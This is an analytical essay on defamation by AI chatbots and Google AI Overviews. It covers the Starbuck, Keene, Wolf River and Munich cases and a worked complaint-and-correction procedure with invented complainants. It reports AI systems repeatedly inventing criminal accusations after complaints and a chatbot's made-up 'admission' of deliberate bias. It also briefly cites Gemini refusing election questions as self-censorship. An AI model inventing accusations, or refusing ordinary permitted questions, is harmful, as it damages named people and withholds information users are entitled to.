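In its dispute with Starbuck, Google argued that letters to its legal department did not show knowledge among the people responsible for its AI. If courts generally accepted that argument, a company could reduce its liability by keeping complaints away from its engineers. Henderson and colleagues had a similar fear, that companies would avoid collecting feedback.

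Private people usually need to prove only negligence, and a complaint is evidence of what a careful company would have checked. Volokh told CJR that they might also have a claim over a product's design flaws, especially if they could show a loss such as a missed job.

### Starbuck's letters and the answers that followed

The most detailed ruling on notice so far is the Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). In December 2023 Starbuck discovered that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, linked him to a white supremacist and would produce arguments for his execution when asked. He posted about it on X and tagged Google, its chief executive and a chief scientist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried unsuccessfully to help him and had resigned.

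Starbuck alleges that false answers continued after Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. His lawyers' letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department. He is suing over 22 answers dated between 14 August and 17 October, which included accusations of rape, of having a criminal record and of shooting a man in the leg. Google has not claimed that any of them is true.

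Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. Delaware's test at this stage is whether a plaintiff could possibly succeed, so she had to give Starbuck the benefit of every reasonable doubt. She did not have the letters or know which statements they identified. She reasoned that they might have listed the same accusations and reached the people who could have acted. She also declined to assume that Google's lawyers had no responsibility for policing its AI.

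The dates give Starbuck's argument mixed support. Five of the answers appeared two days after the second letter, which may have been too soon for Google to fix the problem, though the first letter was two weeks old by then. The October answers are better evidence that Google failed to act. But the accusations kept changing. Google could not have known from a July letter about sexual assault that its software would invent a shooting in October, and a filter built to block the first accusation would not have blocked the second.

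His stronger argument may be that Google knew its software was unreliable about him in particular, even if it couldn't predict what the software would accuse him of next. The obvious remedy would then be for the software to stop answering questions about him, but users would also lose accurate information about a political campaigner who puts pressure on large companies.

Part of the complaint relies on the chatbot's own output. When asked, the chatbot allegedly said that it had given 2,843,917 users false statements about Starbuck and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people like him. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe these statements but disbelieve everything else the chatbot said. The judge let both claims stand because she could not yet rule them out. Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation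 by Google AI* (2025), calls such admissions "red herrings", and he is right, because a chatbot can invent a user count as easily as it can invent a criminal conviction. A server log would be much better evidence.

The figure helped the judge infer that other people had read the 22 answers, as publication requires. Starbuck also describes two people who asked him about false answers in 2025. One was a woman whose mothers' group had looked him up, and the other thought he had joined the Capitol riot. He does not give exact dates, so it's unclear whether they read the answers before or after his letters.

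Google said publicly that the suit mostly concerned Bard hallucinations "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That reply does not address the 22 answers, which all date from 2025. In court, Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the supposed admission of bias. Google could test this if Starbuck has to hand over the full conversations.

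### Keene's complaints

James Keene's case is simpler because he alleges that Google agreed with him. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy and was sentenced to ten years. He won a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and Keene's conviction was expunged. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the court's account. When people searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" in 2025, AI Overviews allegedly said he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The software may have confused Keene with Hall.

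Keene says he complained on 27 May, on 31 May and after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. Another answer on 27 June allegedly described him as imprisoned for life in North Carolina. It came after his first two complaints but in response to a different search, "Is Jimmy Keene still alive".

On 14 September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let Keene continue with his claims about the life sentence. Durkin did not let Keene continue with a claim about an answer that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", probably because the guilty plea made it close enough to the truth. A person might try to have an accurate but unwelcome fact, such as an expunged conviction, removed together with a real falsehood.

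A month later Keene filed an amended complaint. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint describes an Overview of 15 June 2026 that again said he was serving a life sentence in the same prison. If Keene can prove this and the earlier apologies, it would be the clearest repetition in any of the US cases, because Google would have repeated an accusation it had accepted was false almost a year before.

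Google may still have acted in between. A filter might have caught most wordings and missed this one, and under Volokh's theory Google would not be liable for the miss if it had taken reasonable steps. The case could depend on Google's records of what it changed after each apology, which so far are not public.

The other new answers are less useful to Keene as evidence of Google's knowledge. They called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and described his drug conspiracy as also involving weapons. He denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. Complaints about a murder sentence would not have alerted Google to these errors, and a correction would have to remove the claims about guns but keep the drug conspiracy.

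Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X involve an even finer distinction, between an allegation of fraud and a finding of fraud. The SEC, the US financial regulator, accused him of fraud in a cryptocurrency offering that raised about $600,000. A federal court found that he had failed to register the offering but left the fraud allegations undecided, and he settled without admitting or denying them. The disputed answers said that both the SEC and the court had found fraud. He alleges that the answers continued after he told both companies about them.

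The Volokh Conspiracy notes that one such answer was right about the SEC but apparently wrong about the court. Deleting the reference to the court would fix the answer. If Google or X blocked the whole subject instead, investors would lose an accurate warning that the SEC had accused him of fraud and that he had paid a $100,000 penalty.

### Warnings and source links

Companies use disclaimers to argue both that no sensible reader would treat an AI system's answer as fact and that a company that warns people about errors is not reckless about the truth. OpenAI succeeded with both arguments in Georgia, where it could prove which warnings Riehl had seen.

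Google has not yet been able to do the same. It told both courts that its AI products carry warnings, but Keene's lawyer reported running test searches that showed none. Neither judge would assume that readers of the false statements had seen a warning. Both rulings leave open the effect of a disclaimer until there is evidence about where it appeared and what it said.

Judge Durkin also thought that the setting mattered. Riehl had asked a chatbot to write something for him and had seen several signs that it was unreliable. Someone who types a name into Google wants facts and may not have chosen to use AI. Google argued that its Overviews are a "starting point" and that anyone could have opened the linked Wikipedia page, which contained none of the accusations. The judge thought that a citation makes readers less likely to check, because they assume the cited article supports the summary.

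Google's argument would be stronger if most people opened the links. A general warning also doesn't explain why a company kept producing a sentence after agreeing it was false. A warning is therefore a better defence for the first false answer than for one given after a complaint.

### A business that could count its losses

Unlike most subjects of false AI answers, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, could identify people who had read one and acted on it. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the company's sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales, but no government body had ever sued it.

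According to Wolf River Electric's complaint, *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), employees had found a similar statement on 2 September 2024 that described the lawsuit as still under way. One customer ended a $150,000 contract on 5 March, apparently in 2025, after reading about the alleged sales tactics. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company blames the false answers for $25 million in lost sales during 2024 and wants more than $110 million in damages. Wolf River's chief executive said that competitors had repeated the accusation to potential customers.

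The cancelled contract is better evidence than the $25 million, because the customer's reason for leaving links that loss to a specific false statement, while a fall in annual sales could have many causes. Futurism's *Pants on Fire* quotes Volokh as saying that Wolf River "claims they've got the receipts".

Google denies defamation. It says the vast majority of its Overviews are accurate and that it "acted quickly to fix" this problem once it found out. Google may have acted quickly even if the accusation was visible for months, because it may not have known about the accusation when Wolf River discovered it in September. The customer might also have been relying on an older answer. The date of the first complaint to Google, and any copies of answers generated after it, would help show how quickly Google acted. According to Volokh, a federal court has sent the case back to Minnesota's state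 courts because Google missed a deadline.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac also claims a specific loss, a concert that organisers cancelled after seeing a Google AI Overview that allegedly called him a convicted sex offender. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that he is seeking at least $1.5 million in an Ontario lawsuit.

### Whether section 230 protects AI answers

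Complaints would matter much less if section 230 applied to AI output, because it protects companies that carry other people's information even after someone complains, as *Zeran* showed. Volokh thinks section 230 does not cover accusations that an AI invents, a view that CJR described as the consensus in 2024. He discusses it again in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Purnell's contrary reading has less support among scholars, but no high court appears to have rejected it.

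The Delaware decision doesn't settle the matter. Google based its request for dismissal on publication, actual malice and damages, so the judge had no reason to consider section 230. Google also assumed, for that request only, that an AI answer can be defamatory.

A separate ruling, *Bouck*, suggests how a court might approach the question. It let claims against a social media platform proceed on the theory that the platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that this was also an early ruling that binds no other court, and the Ninth Circuit may never confirm it.

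The uncertainty is greatest for summaries. If an AI answer copies a newspaper's sentence word for word, the company can reasonably argue that the newspaper provided the information. Keene's life sentence did not appear in the Wikipedia article, so Google would find it hard to call Wikipedia the source. An exaggerated paraphrase, such as the one about Grybniak, falls between these two cases. Even if courts protected only faithful summaries, a provider could still ignore a complaint that the Hagrid article's quotation was false, because the false words came from the website.

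In early 2024 Google's Gemini would not answer questions about elections or political candidates, and CJR gave this as an example of the self-censorship that more lawsuits could encourage.

### An order not to repeat a statement

In 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to immediately remove statements about the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond from an AI Overview or pay a fine. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" alongside the companies' names, and people who searched for that combination received an Overview that began with "Yes". *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the Overview included claims that the companies used dubious practices such as subscription traps. The court found that the software had confused them with other businesses.

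The publishers had already sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but ASIS International's *Incorrect AI liability* reports that Google did not correct the statements. Google argued that it was not responsible, but the court treated the Overview as Google's own content (Moody, 2026, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*). With ordinary search results, a victim can sue whoever wrote the linked page. No linked page contained these accusations, so only Google could correct them.

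An injunction is a good remedy for someone who mainly wants an accusation to stop. The publishers did not have to show how many customers they had lost or prove actual malice, an American requirement. But the order is temporary, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting it.

Even a good repair might not satisfy such an order. Suppose Google reduced the false answer to one reply in 10,000, and people searched for the publisher 20,000 times a year. If each reply were independent, the accusation would have about an 86% chance of appearing at least once that year. A court could fine Google for any repetition, or only if its precautions had been inadequate. Fining any repetition would give Google a strong reason to show no Overview for these companies. A court would also need to decide which rewordings count as the same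 statement.

Google had good reason to contest the Munich case, because a ruling that it is responsible for its Overviews affects the whole product. It would have much less reason to pay lawyers to defend one true sentence about a surgeon. If it didn't respond to the suit, the judge would hear only the surgeon's side, as American judges did in the fake-defendant cases that Volokh found.

### Who gets as far as court

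The nine US claims made by mid-2026 don't show how often AI systems defame people. The plaintiffs include a radio host, a television producer and an activist who got a same-day reply from Google after posting on X. Wolf River could show a court that it had lost contracts. But a job applicant may be rejected because an employer read an AI system's false statement that they had a criminal conviction, and never learn the reason.

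As with the data protection complaints, the sample leaves out most people whose problem a company fixed promptly. It also leaves out anyone who settled before filing or could not afford a lawyer. Famous plaintiffs can attract attention and legal support more easily, but they often have to prove actual malice. Private plaintiffs face a lower standard of fault, but they might never find the reader who believed the answer.

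## A correction procedure for AI statements, worked through with numbers

Most people who have taken AI companies to regulators or courts seem to have complained about real errors. A free and quick complaints procedure would also attract people who object to accurate answers about themselves.

This example uses two invented complainants. Karin Lind runs a nursery school. A parent tells her that a chatbot said she was convicted of theft in 2019. She has no such conviction. David Marsh heads a city's licensing office. The same chatbot correctly says that the city's ethics board found in 2021 that he had taken gifts from a contractor, and it links to the board's decision. Each complainant writes to the provider that the chatbot's answer about them is false and is ruining their career.

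The procedure below is one way to tell them apart. Nobody has tried all of it, so the case for each step rests on how similar steps have worked elsewhere.

### Filing the complaint

Lind and Marsh would both have to prove who they are. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people who want information kept out of ChatGPT's answers must already supply government-issued ID or an alternative. An ID check would stop much of the impersonation found in copyright fraud. It would also give the reviewer Lind's date of birth, which helps if the conviction belongs to another Karin Lind. It would not stop Marsh, because he is not impersonating anyone.

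Lind has to send an identity document to the company whose product called her a thief. The provider should delete its copy after checking it, and shouldn't pass her details to anyone who opposes her complaint. It could skip the identity check for simple corrections. If a chatbot gets the title of a researcher's paper wrong, for example, the provider can check the title against the paper, whoever reports the mistake.

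OpenAI also asks for links to the relevant chats. Lind has no link because the parent, not Lind, saw the answer. Her account of the question should be enough to open a case, since the provider can run the question itself. If the accusation doesn't appear in a few runs, the provider shouldn't reject her complaint for that reason, since a short test can easily miss a rare answer. A link is still worth asking for when there is one, because it can show whether the user supplied the accusation.

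Providers might not publish any of these rules unless required to. Goodyear examined the trademark policies of 45 platforms, and seven stated no requirements for a notice. A regulator could set one form for all providers.

That form should make people choose between claiming that the statement is false and claiming that it is true but should no longer appear. OpenAI takes both claims through the same request. Separating them would give people with honest privacy complaints a way to make them, which they lacked when they used Google's copyright form instead. Marsh would have to either admit the finding and argue that it no longer matters, or write that the ethics board never made it. A reviewer can check that denial, and a regulator can later hold him to it.

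### Checking the claim

OpenAI tells applicants that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts" and judges accuracy from what they send. EU law lets search engines do much the same, since *TU and RE v Google* requires the complainant to prove that a page is manifestly inaccurate.

The rule works well in Marsh's case, because the board's decision is online and he would need something like a court judgment overturning it. It works badly in Lind's, because no page accuses her of anything and she would have to prove that a trial never took place. A police certificate might help her, but many false accusations don't involve a crime that would show up on one.

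*TU and RE* concerned pages that other people had written. An AI company is better placed to explain where its own system's statement came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a generated statement about a person should be traceable to a supporting source or marked as unsupported. In a complaints procedure, the provider would therefore look for a source first. If a proper search finds no support for an accusation against a private person, the provider stops its system from repeating it. If the search finds a credible source, the complainant has to show that the source is wrong.

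Marsh would then benefit whenever the source was hard to find, perhaps because the board kept its decisions on paper or someone had used a false copyright notice to get them removed from Google's search results. So the reviewer should start with the pages the original answer cited. If the search finds nothing and the allegation is about someone's public duties, the reviewer should ask the relevant public body before the provider removes anything.

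Suppose Marsh also finds a small mistake in the year of the finding, which the chatbot gave as 2020. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022), a summary of the *TU and RE* ruling, counts an inaccuracy in favour of delisting only if it affects a part of the information that is "not of minor importance". On the same principle, the provider should correct the year and keep the finding.

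If Marsh instead argues that the finding is too old to matter, the reviewer must weigh his privacy against the public's interest in the finding. OpenAI considers a person's role in public life, the age of the information and whether it helps users assess someone's professional conduct. A five-year-old finding about gifts is plainly relevant while the official still issues licences, but it might not be 20 years after he retires.

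### Answers while the complaint is open

When someone disputes a statement, the provider first runs a quick search for its source. The search finds no source for the accusation against Lind, so the provider suspends it, and a reviewer confirms or lifts the suspension within a month, the GDPR's normal time limit for a reply. The finding about Marsh stays, with a link and wording that attributes it to the ethics board. If the provider instead suspended every disputed statement on receipt, Marsh could clear his record for the month before a promotion by filling in a form, and if it suspended none, Lind could lose pupils while she waited.

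Marking Lind's supposed conviction as "unsupported" would leave the accusation visible. A note of dispute suits Marsh's sourced finding better, but if anyone could get one on request, notes would appear beside most unwelcome findings and readers would learn to ignore them. It would be sensible to add a note only when there are actual proceedings over the finding, which is also what triggers warnings in search results.

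### The remedy and the retest

The provider should choose the narrowest remedy that fixes the proven error. OpenAI used to offer complainants a block on their whole name instead. A later version of its privacy policy, captured by ConductAtlas (2026), invites people to request "a correction or removal", but this doesn't show that the corrections work. Lind needs the accusation removed, and there is nothing to replace it with. The provider could block answers that link her name and school to theft, although such filters miss some rewordings. It shouldn't block her whole name, because parents looking for a nursery may want to find her.

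The provider then has to test the repair. Staufer and colleagues suggest judging evidence about a model by how stable it is across prompts, random seeds, dates and model versions. For Lind, the provider should include questions that don't name her, such as "Which nursery heads in this town have been convicted of theft?" It should also ask in other languages, with web search on and off. If the accusation is missing from 600 independent answers, the provider can be 95% confident that the accusation's true rate is below about 0.5%, because 0.995^600 is roughly 0.05. This bound applies only to the mix of questions tested.

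The test should also cover true statements about Lind and about other people with her name, to see whether the repair has damaged them.

After a clean result, the provider should repeat the test a few weeks later and close the complaint only if the result is clean again, because accusations can return. Those against the journalist Martin Bernklau came back within days of Microsoft's promised deletion. The provider should then add the questions to a permanent set that it runs on every new model. With 7,000 successful complaints, the set would produce 4.2 million answers per model, so software would have to read them and pass only the suspicious ones to staff. The provider would also have to guard the set closely, because it would list people and the false accusations made against them.

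### Ten thousand complaints

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 complaints in a year and 30% are invalid, meaning that the complainant, like Marsh, has no right to the removal requested. Reviewers grant 90% of the valid complaints and 20% of the invalid ones. These rates are assumptions chosen for illustration. The table also shows what happens if 70% of the complaints are invalid, and what happens if the provider grants every complaint without review.

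| Outcome | 30% invalid, reviewed | 30% invalid, all granted | 70% invalid, reviewed | 70% invalid, all granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right grants | 6,300 | 7,000 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| Wrong grants | 600 | 3,000 | 1,400 | 7,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 700 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Right refusals | 2,400 | 0 | 5,600 | 0 |

The two shares of invalid complaints are close to the shares of copyright requests that Urban and colleagues found questionable in web search and image search. But a questionable request could still be valid, and nobody knows what mix of valid and invalid complaints an AI provider would receive.

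The reviewers are equally accurate in both cases, yet wrong grants rise from about 9% of all grants to 34%, while the grant rate falls from 69% to 41%. A company that published only its grant rate would therefore look stricter in the year when it hid more true information.

The assumption that reviewers grant 20% of invalid complaints may also be too low, since Google granted at least 40% of the questionable image requests. If reviewers granted 40% of invalid complaints and 70% of complaints were invalid, they would wrongly grant 2,800 complaints and correctly grant 2,700.

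Granting everything would spare the people whom reviewers wrongly refuse, but it would hide much more true information. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is. Let *h* be the harm of a wrong refusal divided by the harm of a wrong grant. Review does less total harm than granting everything when:

- 600 + 700*h* < 3,000, or *h* below about 3.4, if 30% of complaints are invalid
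- 1,400 + 300*h* < 7,000, or *h* below about 18.7, if 70% are invalid

Suppose that leaving a false conviction in place is ten times as harmful as hiding a true finding. If 30% of complaints are invalid, granting them all does less harm than reviewing them (3,000 units against 7,600). If 70% are invalid, review does less harm (4,400 units against 7,000). Two people who agree about the harms could therefore disagree about the procedure because they expect different shares of invalid complaints.

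The mix would probably change, however, because more people like Marsh would complain if every complaint succeeded. If the number of valid complaints stayed at 7,000 and invalid ones rose to 70% of the total, there would be about 16,300 wrong grants, which is more than twice the harm of reviewing the original 10,000 complaints.

The value of *h* should also vary between complaints, because hiding an official's misconduct, for example, can harm everyone who depends on his decisions. If a wrong refusal did only half as much harm as a wrong grant, and 70% of complaints were invalid, refusing everything would do slightly less harm than review (1,500 against 1,550). This supports asking for little proof when someone disputes an unsourced accusation about a private person, and for strong proof when an official disputes a documented finding.

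The calculation leaves out the cost of review. At two hours each, 10,000 complaints would occupy about 12 full-time staff. For comparison, Goodyear notes that eBay had over 200 employees working only on infringement when Tiffany sued it.

### When nobody can object

Lind will know if the provider wrongly refuses her complaint, and she can appeal, but nobody who loses by the decision will find out if it wrongly grants Marsh's. Copyright takedown relies on uploaders to object. The closest parallel in copyright is web search, where, as Urban and colleagues point out, the search engine has no duty to tell a site's owner that it has removed a link. The owner may still notice the loss of visitors. A sentence missing from a chatbot's answer has no uploader to object, and a resident who asks about Marsh just gets a slightly shorter answer.

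The dispute body in Fiala and Husovec's laboratory game relied on uploaders to bring cases, so its results are a poor guide here.

Appeals can make the imbalance worse. Suppose 70% of complaints are invalid, everyone who is refused appeals, and a second reviewer decides afresh with the same accuracy as the first. The appeals would correct 270 of the 300 wrong refusals, but they would also grant 1,120 more invalid complaints, raising wrong grants from 1,400 to 2,520. An appeal should therefore require new evidence or point to a specific mistake, so that Marsh can't appeal just to get a second decision. Lind could use an appeal to submit a police certificate. The only further step OpenAI mentions is a complaint to a data protection authority, which can take years.

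Someone else has to represent the users' interests. The ethics board, or a newspaper that covered its decision, could do this because it knows the facts about Marsh and has a reason to want people to find them. Ulgen (2023) notes in *Case C-460/20, TU, RE v. Google LLC (C.J.E.U.)* that EU law doesn't require search engines to consult a page's publisher.

Contacting a publisher also reveals that someone has complained. A newspaper might then write about the official who tried to hide his record, and Marsh would have little reason to call that unfair. But a similar letter about a man acquitted years ago could revive the story he wanted people to forget. Some publishers would defend a falsehood, and a statement drawn from a model's weights may have no identifiable publisher. Contacting the publisher is most useful when it is a public body, because the provider can ask whether a decision still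 stands without mentioning a complaint.

An independent reviewer could argue for the users even though it published nothing itself. *Using Experimental Evidence to Design Optimal Notice and Takedown Process* (Fiala and Husovec, 2018) proposes a dispute body whose decisions also protect the platform from liability to the copyright holder. An AI provider would want similar protection before following a reviewer's advice to keep a statement.

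The EU's dispute bodies, of which Eder and colleagues count nine, wait for someone to bring a case, and nobody would bring this one. The provider would therefore have to refer certain cases automatically, such as every plan to suppress a sourced finding about an official or a licensed professional. The reviewer would also need binding powers. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in May 2026 that Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms had carried out its decisions to remove harmful content. Funding is another difficulty, because a reviewer that depended on AI companies' money would face constant questions about its independence. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*.

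Auditors could check for wrong grants without anyone objecting, by drawing 200 of the year's grants at random and investigating each one thoroughly. At the assumed rates, they would expect to find about 17 wrong grants if 30% of complaints were invalid and about 68 if 70% were, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A regulator could then fine a provider for careless suppression, which otherwise costs the provider almost nothing.

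But finding 17 wrong grants leaves the other 583 in place. An auditor who uses the same search engine as the reviewer will miss the same hidden sources, and the results may arrive after Marsh has been promoted. Auditing is still the best general substitute for the missing objector, because it covers every kind of complaint and requires modest resources. Automatic referral could be reserved for cases like Marsh's, where waiting for an audit would do the most harm.

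### Penalties and a public log

Urban and colleagues wanted people who send copyright notices to swear that their substantive claims are accurate, and to be liable for reckless falsehoods as well as deliberate ones. Marsh has signed a statement that he knows is false, and he is easy to find because the provider has his identity document. It is harder to find someone to sue him, because the residents who never learned about the gifts don't know they have a grievance and couldn't prove a loss. A regulator would have to impose a fixed penalty instead.

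Lind might get a date wrong or misunderstand a question on the form, and the threat of a fine for carelessness could stop her from complaining. Individuals should therefore face penalties only for deliberate lies. Reputation firms that file hundreds of complaints can reasonably be liable for recklessness too, and could pay a fee for each complaint beyond a certain number. Lind shouldn't have to pay anything, because the mistake she wants corrected isn't hers.

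Urban and colleagues recommended a central public archive of copyright takedown notices, with individual senders' names removed at least temporarily. An archive of complaints about AI answers would also have to leave out the disputed words, since mentioning a nursery head and a theft could identify Lind. The public version could list the type of allegation, whether the person held public office, whether the reviewer found a source, the remedy and the name of any firm that filed the complaint. Auditors would see the full record.

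The log could also show, for each website, how many suppressed statements it had supported. The ethics board might then notice that a provider had suppressed an answer based on one of the board's decisions, and ask why. A board that publishes three decisions a year could probably guess that the answer concerned Marsh. That loss of privacy is reasonable for a serving official when the board has already published the finding. For private people, the log should combine small sources into larger groups, so that a count of one doesn't point to a particular person.
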